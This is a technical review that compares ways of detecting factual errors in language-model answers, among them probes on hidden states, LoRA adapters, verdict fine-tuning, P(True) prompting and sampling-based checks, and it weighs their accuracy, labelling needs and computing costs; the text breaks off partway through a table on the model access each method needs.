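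The researchers ran further tests on LongFact++, their larger and more varied set of prompts, and on three more models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They trained each detector for these models on only 2,000 labelled answers. On LongFact, the linear probes for these models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85, and the LoRA probes had 0.87 to 0.89. Across all 16 combinations of model and test set, the LoRA probe had the higher AUROC, by 0.011 to 0.056, and it had the higher recall in 15.

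This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. Faulty labels are a more serious concern, because a LoRA probe has far more trainable parameters than a linear probe and could be better at learning the labelling program's consistent errors. A human annotator checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them.

Two results count against this explanation. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabelled 224 of the test answers, the detectors' scores rose by about 0.01 on average. If the detectors had mainly learned the habits of the original labeller, Claude Sonnet 4, their scores should have fallen. But the two labellers come from the same developer and may share some habits. The trivia results are stronger evidence because those labels depend on known correct answers. The LoRA probe still led the linear probe on these questions, by 0.047 with the 8B model and 0.035 with the 70B model.

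The main comparison by Obeso and colleagues supports training a classifier together with LoRA, but it does not include P(True) or fine-tuning the model to give a verdict in words. They tested yes-or-no questions separately, on whole sentences, and found that fine-tuning the model on these questions helped only a little.

### What each study calls a probe

"Fine-tuning beats probing" means something different in each study, because the probes differ in the classifier, the layer and the text that the model reads:

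| Study | Classifier | Hidden states it reads | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Small neural network | Last layer, or an average over all layers | A claim and a request to judge it |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Small neural network | Last layer | A question and a proposed answer |
| Obeso and colleagues | Linear | One layer, 95% of the way through the model | The user's request and the whole answer |
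| Bhandari and colleagues | Linear and neural versions | The layer that did best on validation data, from layer 10 onwards | An answer followed by "True" or "False" |

Fine-tuning beat neural probes in the first two studies, so the limits of linear probes don't explain its advantage there. Those limits might explain part of the gap in the third study, where the only other trained method compared with the LoRA probe was a linear probe. But other experiments with ordinary labels have found little difference between linear and neural probes, so using a neural probe would probably not close the whole 0.04 gap.

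The choice of layer may have mattered more. The probes in all three comparisons used hidden states from the last layer or one near it, but probes often work better on middle layers, as Azaria and Mitchell's did with Llama 2.

Qin and colleagues tried four inputs for their probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. The four were the final token's hidden state in the last layer, the average hidden state over all tokens in that layer, the average of those two vectors, and the final token's hidden state averaged over all layers. None of these is a single middle layer. The last one includes the middle layers but mixes them with others that may be much less informative. A probe at a well-chosen middle layer might have closed a gap of one or two points.

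Fine-tuning is less sensitive to the choice of layer. If a middle layer contains useful information that the last layer has lost, training can adjust the layers in between to preserve it.

Probes can also improve without any change to the model. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compares linear probes with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's hidden state. It covers five instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion weights and three sets of short-answer questions. Attention probes beat linear ones in every setting. The paper also includes a prompting baseline, in which the model states its confidence without writing an answer.

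The task there is to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. A detector that checks a written claim has more information, so the advantage of attention probes might be larger or smaller for that task. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can get more from unchanged hidden states than a simple linear probe does.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* addresses the objection about layers more directly, because it compares its method with a linear probe on the layer that performed best on validation data. The method's trained input vectors still improved AUROC over this probe in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on the medical questions of MedQA, where the improvement was small and its confidence interval included zero.

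These intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions and recalculates the difference between the two methods. This measures the uncertainty of the difference itself, which the comparison by Qin and colleagues does not do. The results show that training the hidden states can help even when the competing linear probe reads from a well-chosen layer, although the method is not fine-tuning in the usual sense.

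## Why does fine-tuning tend to win?

Trained probes usually beat a plain P(True) prompt, and fine-tuning usually beats a probe. Trained detectors may do better than prompts because they learn from labelled examples or because they use information in the hidden states that the model's answers leave out. Probes have both advantages too, so when fine-tuning beats a probe, the most likely reasons are that it changes the hidden states or trains far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Any trained detector might also rely on shortcuts, such as learning which topics the model often gets wrong.

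### Labels

On LongFact claims from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe scored 4.5 points higher in balanced accuracy than P(True), and fine-tuning added another 1.7. So a supervised probe already achieves most of fine-tuning's gain over a plain prompt. Qin and colleagues attribute the probe's gain to the labels and the further gain from fine-tuning to the updated hidden states. This is plausible, but the probe also reads the hidden states directly, unlike P(True), and their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the labels.

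The simplest way labels can help is by correcting a bad threshold. Suppose a model gives a typical false claim a P(True) of 0.80 and a typical true claim 0.95. Both would pass a threshold of 0.5, but with a few labelled examples we could find that 0.9 works much better. But a better threshold can't explain the probe's lead on LongFact, because Qin and colleagues also used labelled claims to choose the threshold for P(True). The probe must have been better at separating true claims from false ones.

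Labels also contain facts. If a training example marks "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558" as false, the detector gets information that the original model may have lacked. This could help it with other claims about Mary, but not with claims about unrelated people.

### Information that the answers leave out

A model's hidden states can contain information about correctness that its answers don't show. How much of this information is missing from the output depends on how a researcher reads the output.

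Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

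The model's probabilities were informative, but they were shifted so far towards "YES" that it always gave that answer. "YES" had a larger lead over "NO" when the conclusion was valid, and this lead alone had an AUROC of 0.887. P(True) would rank the conclusions identically, since it depends only on the same lead. Fitting a single threshold on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by removing the shift.

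The hidden states added about 0.08 to the AUROC in the smallest model, but only about 0.01 in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Still, the probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions (out of 1,200) that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

The gap can be much wider when the model has to state its confidence as a number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asked three models to predict news events and trained probes to estimate whether each prediction would prove correct. One of them, EF-8B, had been through special training for forecasting. The table puts their results next to those from the logic test:

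| Model and task | What the model reports | AUROC of the report | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | Probability of "YES" | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | Probability of "YES" | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | Probability of "YES" | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| EF-8B, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.768 |
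| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | Stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.783 |

With EF-8B, the probe was no better at ranking predictions, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The two GLM models lost more information when they stated a number. In some cases, their reasoning revealed an answer or a probability before the point where the probe read it, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those cases. The probe still had a clear lead with GLM-4.5-Air (0.110), but its lead with GLM-4.7-Flash fell to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

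*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the problem as a "readout failure", meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach the model's stated confidence. It cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. But a probe would add less to P(True) than these comparisons suggest, because P(True) avoids much of the failure. On LongFact, P(True) was 16.5 points ahead of stated probabilities.

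Hidden states also don't always contain a strong signal about correctness. In a multiple-choice experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes could predict both the model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence. But the hidden states predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the calibrated measure's 0.62.

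A probe may also detect one kind of error well but miss the kind a user wants to catch. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Linear probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but were no better than chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong (0.47 to 0.53). Stated confidence didn't help either, because the models gave almost only very high or very low values, and error rates were about the same for both. The researchers had trained the probes to detect planted errors, so a probe trained on final answers might have done better.

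Fine-tuning can teach a model to express a signal that its hidden states already contain. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a probe on a reasoning model's hidden states, then fine-tunes the model to state the probe's score as its confidence, after which the probe is no longer needed. Verdict fine-tuning may do something similar without a probe. But a detector that only learned to report what was already in the hidden states should do about as well as a good probe. Learning to report this signal can therefore explain why trained detectors beat prompts, but it explains fine-tuning's lead over probes only if those probes missed much of the signal.

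### Changed hidden states

Two of the comparisons isolate the effect of changing the hidden states. Kapoor and colleagues trained the same small neural network with and without LoRA, and on open-ended questions it needed LoRA to do well. Obeso and colleagues made the same comparison with a linear classifier, and LoRA raised its AUROC in every test. Within each comparison, the classifier and the labels were the same, so the improvement must come from LoRA.

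It is less clear what the adapter does. The original hidden states may contain the right information in a form the classifier can't use, and the adapter may rearrange it. Or the information may never reach the token where the classifier reads it. For example, a model may be able to retrieve 1553 if asked for the year Mary became queen, but may not retrieve it when it only processes the claim that she became queen in 1558. A probe can use only what the original model computed, whereas an adapter can change how the attention layers move information between tokens. Training could therefore lead the model to retrieve the date and compare it with the one in the claim. This account is conjecture because none of the three comparisons traced these changes inside the model.

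When Obeso and colleagues strongly penalised the adapter for altering the model's next-token probabilities, the adapter kept nine tenths of its lead over the linear probe. Most of the changes that improve detection must therefore have little effect on the text the model generates.

Fine-tuning may also help simply because it produces a model that makes better use of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a model that runs its layers several times over. The task was to predict from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether the final answer would be correct. For answers that had not yet reached a conclusion, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did better than the word-frequency classifier, and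 the probe did not beat it, even though the fine-tuned model had no access to the hidden states of the model writing the answers.

When Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned one model to judge another, they similarly found that Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. If fine-tuning worked mainly by giving a model access to its private signals, Llama should have had the advantage.

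### Do detectors learn which topics attract errors?

A detector can score well without judging the answer. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to listening to a friend who dabbles in many languages. A listener who speaks only English can guess how likely a mistake is by recognising the language, if they know how often the friend makes mistakes in each one. Similarly, a detector could learn that a model often fails on organic chemistry and flag every answer on the subject.

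They tested this by changing the training data for verdict fine-tuning. They replaced each of the model's answers with an incorrect option but kept the question's original label, which recorded whether the model had answered it correctly. Every answer was now wrong, whatever its label, so the detector could learn only from the questions. If normal fine-tuning merely learned which questions are difficult, the swap should have made no difference.

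The detector trained on swapped answers did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe. But it was clearly worse than a detector trained on the real answers. So part of what fine-tuning learns is patterns in the questions, and the rest is whether the answer fits the question.

The classifiers that Kapoor and colleagues trained on sentence embeddings support the same conclusion. They performed about as well as the probe on open-ended questions. The embeddings came from the openly available sBERT and an OpenAI service, so they contained no information about what happened inside the model that wrote the answer. The result was similar for answers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Labels and a summary of the text were apparently enough to get most of the probe's performance.

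The two results suggest that the probe relied heavily on the question's subject and difficulty, although equal scores don't prove that two detectors work the same way. Such a shortcut is less likely to explain fine-tuning's lead. The fine-tuned detector scored well above both the swapped-answer detector and the embeddings, so it must have learned something about the answers themselves.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a different test of how much a probe depends on its own model. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. One reason is that language models tend to get the same questions wrong. On factual questions, any two of the models tested were both right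 or both wrong about 80% of the time.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In this subset, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Hidden states therefore contain some private information about factual recall, but it makes little difference on an ordinary test set. The researchers applied these probes to the question before the model answered it, so the advantage could be larger for a probe applied to a finished claim.

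Shortcuts can also come from the answer's appearance. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write logical conclusions instead of judging them, and trained a classifier on ten simple features such as length, format and completeness. For the 4B model's conclusions, this classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so many errors were obvious from the text. Claims from long answers have more uniform wording, which should make this shortcut less useful.

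In the researchers' original task, where the model judged a given conclusion, part of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 when they removed the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. Wording helped much less when they made invalid conclusions by swapping the roles of two things in a sentence, and the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. A high overall score can therefore come partly from guessing based on wording.

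### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked more closely at what models learn from fine-tuning. They trained 10 open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Each detector was a LoRA probe with a linear classifier at the end of the model. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and they tested each detector on categories not in its training data, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

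They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They also measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whether or not it favoured the correct option:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose the model has to choose the year of Mary's accession from four options. It gives 1558 a probability of 0.97 and the other three, including the correct 1553, 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. If it gave all four options 0.25, its accuracy would be 0.25 and its consistency would be zero.

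Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73 on the test questions. But the predictions did not always follow accuracy most closely. These are the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
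|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplication problems, which closely resembled the training problems. The medical specialties differed much more from one another. The detector gave high scores to many medical questions on which the model reliably chose the wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often lower.

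Other tests supported the explanation that similarity to the training data matters. Detectors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as similarity to the training data decreased.

The detectors learned to track consistency early in training. With science and medicine, they later learned to track accuracy on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the test categories. Yax and colleagues liken accuracy tracking to the view of an outside observer, who can learn from experience where a model tends to fail. That experience closely resembles the record of a friend's mistakes in Kapoor and colleagues' analogy.

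This matters most for errors that a model makes confidently. If it gives 1558 every time, a detector that tracks consistency will treat the answer as reliable. Training can correct this if the labelled examples include similar questions that the model gets wrong, but it doesn't seem to teach a general ability to recognise confident errors. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals, because a false belief and a true one can produce the same signal. On unfamiliar subjects, fine-tuning may then do little more than estimate, with less computation, what repeated sampling measures.

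Yax and colleagues' experiment is limited evidence about factual claims. The detectors received the question and the options but not the model's chosen answer, so they could not check whether that answer was right. Kapoor and colleagues' swapped-answer test shows that a detector can improve a lot when given the answer. Yax and colleagues also didn't train probes on unchanged hidden states, so their results explain what detectors learn through fine-tuning but not why fine-tuning beats a probe.

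### More trained parameters

Fine-tuning might win partly because it trains more parameters and can therefore fit more complicated patterns. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 trained parameters. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million, roughly a thousand times as many. The main results from Qin and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues, and Obeso and colleagues don't include a probe and an adapter with equal numbers of trained parameters, so they can't rule out this explanation.

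Making the probe larger seldom helps much. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiments with neural probes and got similar results, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes consistently did best. Qin and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues also already used neural probes. A probe the size of Azaria and Mitchell's has about 1.09 million parameters, so the adapter above would have only about four times as many.

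However, a parameter inside the model can do things that a parameter in the probe can't, such as changing which tokens the model draws on. Results from prompt embedding probes hint that where parameters are placed matters more than how many there are. These probes add trained vectors of only a few thousand numbers each to the input, yet they usually beat the best linear probe. Extra parameters can also hurt a detector when there is little data, because it may memorise its training examples. Qin and colleagues trained on about 1,900 claims, or twice that if their total is for each kind of claim.

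Yax and colleagues held the number of trained parameters constant in one experiment. They moved the classifier from the end of the model to the middle, which left only half the layers for the adapter to change, and doubled the adapter's rank to compensate. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The detectors still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy more closely than consistency, even on arithmetic. Detectors with the same number of trained parameters can therefore behave quite differently depending on which layers the adapter can change. This experiment comes closest to controlling for capacity, but both versions used LoRA, so it doesn't show how a probe with as many parameters as the adapter would compare.

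### Which explanations have direct support?

The best-supported explanation for fine-tuning's lead over probes is that it changes the hidden states. Kapoor et al. and Obeso et al. both added an adapter while keeping the same classifier, and detection improved. How the adapter helps is still conjecture, and so is the role of capacity, because the adapter also adds parameters.

Classifiers on sentence embeddings did about as well as the probe, which is direct evidence that labels help even without access to the answering model. The swapped-answer experiment is equally direct evidence that detectors learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly, and that normal fine-tuning learns more than this. Unused information does exist, but in the logic test most of it was already present in the probabilities that P(True) uses. Nobody has shown how much it contributes on claims from long answers.

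It is also unclear how much of the small lead on LongFact comes from learning where a particular model tends to fail, and how much from judging claims better. Separating the two would require a test on topics absent from the training data, with adapters of several ranks and neural probes of matching size at the best layer.

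## How much labelled data and computing does each method need?

Prompting can be used without labels, whereas probes and fine-tuned models learn from labelled examples. In one experiment, about a thousand examples were enough for fine-tuning to beat prompting. Labelling long answers is expensive and can cost far more than training. The computing needed to run a detector depends mainly on how many extra tokens the model has to process.

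### How many labelled examples are enough?

P(True) needs no labels if the threshold is 0.5, but models tend to be overconfident, so 0.5 is often a poor choice. Qin and colleagues used 20% of their labelled claims to choose a threshold for each method, including the prompting methods. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling.

Users also need labels to find out how well a detector works on their own text. If a detector catches about 70% of errors, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 false claims. If 8.5% of claims are false, as in Qin and colleagues' pilot sample, someone has to label about 3,800 claims to find that many.

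The best evidence on fine-tuning comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who trained detectors on 200 to 20,000 graded answers and tested them on open-ended exam questions. With about 1,000 examples, fine-tuning beat P(True) and the sampling method, and did almost as well as with 20,000. More examples improved both calibration and the ranking of answers, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. About 1,000 examples are probably enough because the model can already process the question and the answer, so training only has to adjust how it scores them.

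That learning curve is for whole answers to exam questions, and claims from long answers could need more examples. On LongFact, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes trained on 2,000 long answers did almost as well (AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89) as those trained on about 25,000 (0.89 and 0.90). The two groups of probes used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data, but it suggests that the additional answers helped only a little. Each long answer also contains many labelled entities, so 2,000 answers provide far more than 2,000 labels.

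A linear probe has only a few thousand parameters to fit, so it might need less data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of what they wanted to detect (positives) and many examples without it (negatives), 1,750 for one task and 340 for the other. Using all the negatives, rather than equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on the first task and 0.055 on the second. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared (0.000 and 0.007).

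However, the two tasks were recognising spam emails and recognising dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark, not detecting factual errors. The researchers also kept only items where the model knew the right answer, which excludes the gaps in knowledge that cause many factual errors. They describe spam as a relatively simple concept for modern models, but a wrong date looks much like a right one, so a probe for factual errors will probably need more than a handful of examples.

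Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam to make up for the shortage. Doubling the number of positives with generated spam raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails. The same could happen to a factual-error detector trained on synthetic errors written by a language model. Larger models generally needed fewer positives.

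The training sets in studies of factual errors vary enormously in size:

| Study | Detectors | Training examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Linear and neural probes | About 280 per dataset | Existing benchmarks |
| Qin and colleagues | Neural probe, verdict fine-tuning | About 1,900 claims, or 3,800 if their total counts only one kind of claim | Google Search, judged by the model under test |
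| Kapoor and colleagues | Neural probe, the same probe with LoRA, verdict fine-tuning | About 20,000 answers | Reference answers |
| Obeso and colleagues | Linear probe, LoRA probe | 2,000 to 25,000 answers, most with many entities | Mostly web search, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Linear and neural probes | 643,000 to 1.22 million per model | Automatic matching with reference answers |

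Bhandari and colleagues used the largest labelled set, and its labels were the easiest to produce. Labelling required only a trivia dataset with known answers and a program to compare strings of text.

### Making labels for long answers

Long answers have no reference answer, so a person or an automated system has to check each statement. Obeso and colleagues first collected prompts that lead models to write many checkable details. They combined LongFact with about ten times as many new prompts, including questions about specialised topics and landmark court cases, and requests for cited research. They had also tried less famous court cases, but the models often refused to answer, and a detector can learn little from refusals.

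The researchers then gave each prompt and answer to Claude Sonnet 4, which picked out names, dates, citations and other entities and searched the web for evidence. It marked each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as errors.

The labelling model can hallucinate too. In one example, it flagged a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, although the answer it was checking never mentioned Accel Partners. The researchers therefore discarded any label whose text did not exactly match a passage in the answer. This filter does not remove wrong labels for passages that do appear in the answer.

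Labelling each answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. The five models' training sets contained 22,000 long answers in all, so labelling them would cost about $15,400 at that rate. Labelling them one after another would take 275 hours, but the researchers labelled many at the same time.

The same money would pay for direct web checks of 22,000 answers, so training a detector saves money only for someone who wants to check many more answers than that. However, a detector can also flag errors while the model is still writing. The researchers have published their data, and labelled answers from one model can help train a detector for another, which reduces the cost for later users.

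Labels for short trivia answers are much easier to produce than labels for long answers, but they are not a full substitute. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes only on short trivia answers and tested them on long answers. The AUROC of these probes was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap.

Qin and colleagues had each model use Google Search to label claims from its own answers. This avoids paying for a stronger model, but an 8-billion-parameter model may mislabel claims that a stronger one would label correctly from the same search results. The researchers do not report checking these labels against human judgments.

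### Rare errors make balanced sets expensive

A balanced training set needs as many false claims as true ones, and false claims are much harder to find. Finding each of the 223 false claims in Qin and colleagues' pilot sample took about 12 labels, and the researchers then discarded 2,171 true claims to balance the set.

At the same rate, a set of 500 true and 500 false claims would require about 450 answers and 5,900 labels, about 4,900 of which would go unused. If only 2% of claims were false, finding 500 false ones would take 25,000 labels. A detector for a more accurate model is therefore likely to need more labelling, even if training it takes no longer.

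A researcher can keep the surplus true claims and give each false claim more weight in the loss, so that the two groups count equally. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this with their linear probes. Their results suggest that the weighting helps most when there are very few errors, so Qin and colleagues, who had 223, might have gained little from it.

Another option is to choose prompts that produce more errors. Obeso and colleagues did this partly by asking for as many specific details as possible. But the errors in the training data may then differ from those in ordinary use.

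### What wrong labels do to a detector

A human annotator agreed with Obeso and colleagues' labelling program on 84% of the labels checked, but the sample had only 50 labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. This check also can't detect errors that the program never marked.

In the test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the program caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unchanged text.

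The program correctly labelled every planted error that it marked as an entity. It missed the other 175 because it never picked them out for checking, so a better search engine alone would not have caught them. The training loss reduces the damage by giving tokens outside marked entities a tenth of the weight, so a probe receives only a small penalty for flagging an unmarked error. The researchers warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than ordinary model output, so the labels may be worse in practice.

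Random labelling mistakes blur the difference between true and false claims in the training data. Suppose a labelling program catches 80.6% of false claims and wrongly flags 15.8% of true ones, in a set with equal numbers of each. About 16% of the claims it labels false are then true, and about 19% of those it labels true are false. A simple probe can use the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. These mistakes shrink that difference to about 65% of its real size, so the probe needs about 2.4 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well.

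More data can make up for random mistakes but not for consistent ones, which the detector learns to copy.

Wrong labels also distort test scores. In a test labelled with the same error rates, a perfect detector would appear to catch 84% of the false claims and accept 81% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. The effect is worse when false claims are rare. If 85 of 1,000 claims were false, the program would label 214 as false, including 145 that were true. A perfect detector would then have a measured balanced accuracy of only 65%.

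Obeso and colleagues' tests are probably less distorted than this last example, because their prompts encourage errors and they score only the entities that the program marked. Still, they acknowledge that label errors limit performance and reduce confidence in the measured scores.

### How much computing does one answer take?

The methods differ far more in the computing they need than in their accuracy. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes a 500-token answer containing 20 claims. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 16 billion operations. Writing the whole answer takes about 8 trillion.

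The table compares this with the computing needed to check the answer. Its figures are rough calculations, not measurements from any of the studies. They are based on assumed lengths of 80 tokens for a request to judge one claim, including the claim, and another 150 for a reasoned verdict. For SelfCheckGPT, the assumptions are 20 further answers of 500 tokens each, with the model comparing every claim with every answer at 550 tokens per comparison.

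| Method | Extra tokens processed | Extra operations | Compared with writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that reads the original pass | 0 | 4 million | 0.0000005 times |
| P(True) | 1,600 | 26 trillion | 3.2 times |
| Probe with a new pass for each claim | 1,600 | 26 trillion | 3.2 times |
| Verdict fine-tuning | 1,600 | 26 trillion | 3.2 times |
| Verdict after reasoning | 4,600 | 74 trillion | 9.2 times |
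| SelfCheckGPT, with 20 further answers | 230,000 | 3,700 trillion | 460 times |

A linear probe adds almost no computation only if it reads the hidden states that the model computed while writing the answer, as Obeso and colleagues' linear probes do. The probe then needs about 8,200 operations per token, compared with the model's 16 billion.

Qin and colleagues' probe reads hidden states from a new prompt that contains one claim and a request to judge it, so the model has to process 20 prompts to check 20 claims. The probe's own calculations add almost no computing, so the total is about the same as for P(True). Training the probe takes less computing than verdict fine-tuning, but it doesn't check claims any faster.

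Running a verdict fine-tuned model also takes about as much computing as P(True), because a small LoRA adapter adds well under 1% to the operations. Merging the adapter into the model's weights removes these extra operations.

A LoRA probe needs only slightly more computation than a linear probe if the adapter is active while the model generates the answer. If the original model generates the answer, the adapted model has to process all 500 tokens afterwards, which takes another 8 trillion operations. In this example, that is still less than P(True) needs to check 20 claims separately.

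Methods that score individual claims also need a model to split the answer into claims first. That model might read 600 tokens of instructions and answer, then write another 400 to list 20 short claims. This would add 16 trillion operations, twice as many as writing the answer. Detectors that score the original tokens don't need this step.

Storing and reusing intermediate results can avoid some of this computation. Most of the P(True) prompt is the same for every claim, so a system can process the shared instructions once. If they make up 55 of the 80 tokens, the total falls from 26 trillion operations to about 9 trillion. For SelfCheckGPT, a system can process each additional answer once and reuse the result for all 20 claims, which cuts the computation from 460 times that of the original answer to about 80 times.

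The comparisons can also be made with a smaller model. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, used a much smaller one that judges whether two texts contradict each other. Most of the computing then goes into writing the further answers, which takes about 20 times as much as writing the original.

Operation counts understate the delay from methods that generate a lot of text. A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate new tokens one after another. A P(True) check is quick because it needs only the probabilities for a single next token, while a reasoned verdict comes only after the model has generated the whole explanation. Running several checks at the same time shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

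### Using expensive checks less often

Combining a method that needs few model calls with one that needs many can save much of this computation. Valentin and colleagues measured computation by the number of calls to a large language model. On trivia questions, a combination of P(True) and SelfCheckGPT did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. The combination needs labelled data, although neither method does on its own, because it uses logistic regression to combine their scores. The researchers used 80% of their labelled data to calibrate the scores, or about 14,000 of the nearly 18,000 trivia questions. A smaller set might have been enough, but they did not report a learning curve.

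A cheap detector can also select which cases to send to an expensive one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model that classified the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also tested a combination that used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

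The reduction in computation should also apply to detecting factual errors, but the accuracy may not. A large language model can often detect a malicious request from its wording, but it may not have the information to judge whether an obscure date is right. Passing uncertain claims to a second model helps only if that model has more relevant information or can look the facts up.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an option between a linear probe and a full new pass. It uses a small extra module that many recent models already have for drafting several tokens ahead, and adds between one and five trained vectors to the module's input and a linear classifier to its output. The module reuses stored calculations from writing the text, so each additional classifier needs less than 1% as much computing as the base model. The method matched or beat specialised safety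 classifiers on multilingual requests, but the researchers did not test it on factual errors.

Bhandari and colleagues' probe could need similarly little computing for short answers. It reads the hidden state at the word "True" after the answer, so a system that has stored the earlier calculations has to process only one more token.

### Training time

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B on their full dataset in under two hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Even at $10 an hour, the training would cost less than $20, compared with an estimated $15,400 for the labels.

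Kapoor and colleagues report one to three GPU days for each training run, using four older RTX 8000 processors. If that figure is the total for all four, a run took 6 to 18 hours. Each run had 10,000 steps of 32 examples, for a total of 320,000 examples, or about 16 passes through the training set. The difference from Obeso and colleagues is probably due more to the hardware and the length of training than to the choice between a verdict and a classifier.

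Training a probe takes less computing than fine-tuning with LoRA because the model processes each labelled text only once. The researcher saves the hidden states and can then fit many probes to them. LoRA changes the hidden states at every training step, so the model has to process the texts again on each pass through the data. LoRA training also requires calculating how each layer contributed to the error.

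Saving the hidden states takes little space if the probe reads one token per claim. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each state takes about 8 kilobytes, so 2,000 claims need about 16 megabytes. If the probe is instead trained on every token of 8,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, the states from a single layer would take about 66 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long texts raised costs more than tenfold because of the time spent moving this data through memory.

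### What access does each method need?

A company may offer a model only as an online service, which rules out some of the methods:

| Method | What the user needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Stated probability, verdict after reasoning | Text |
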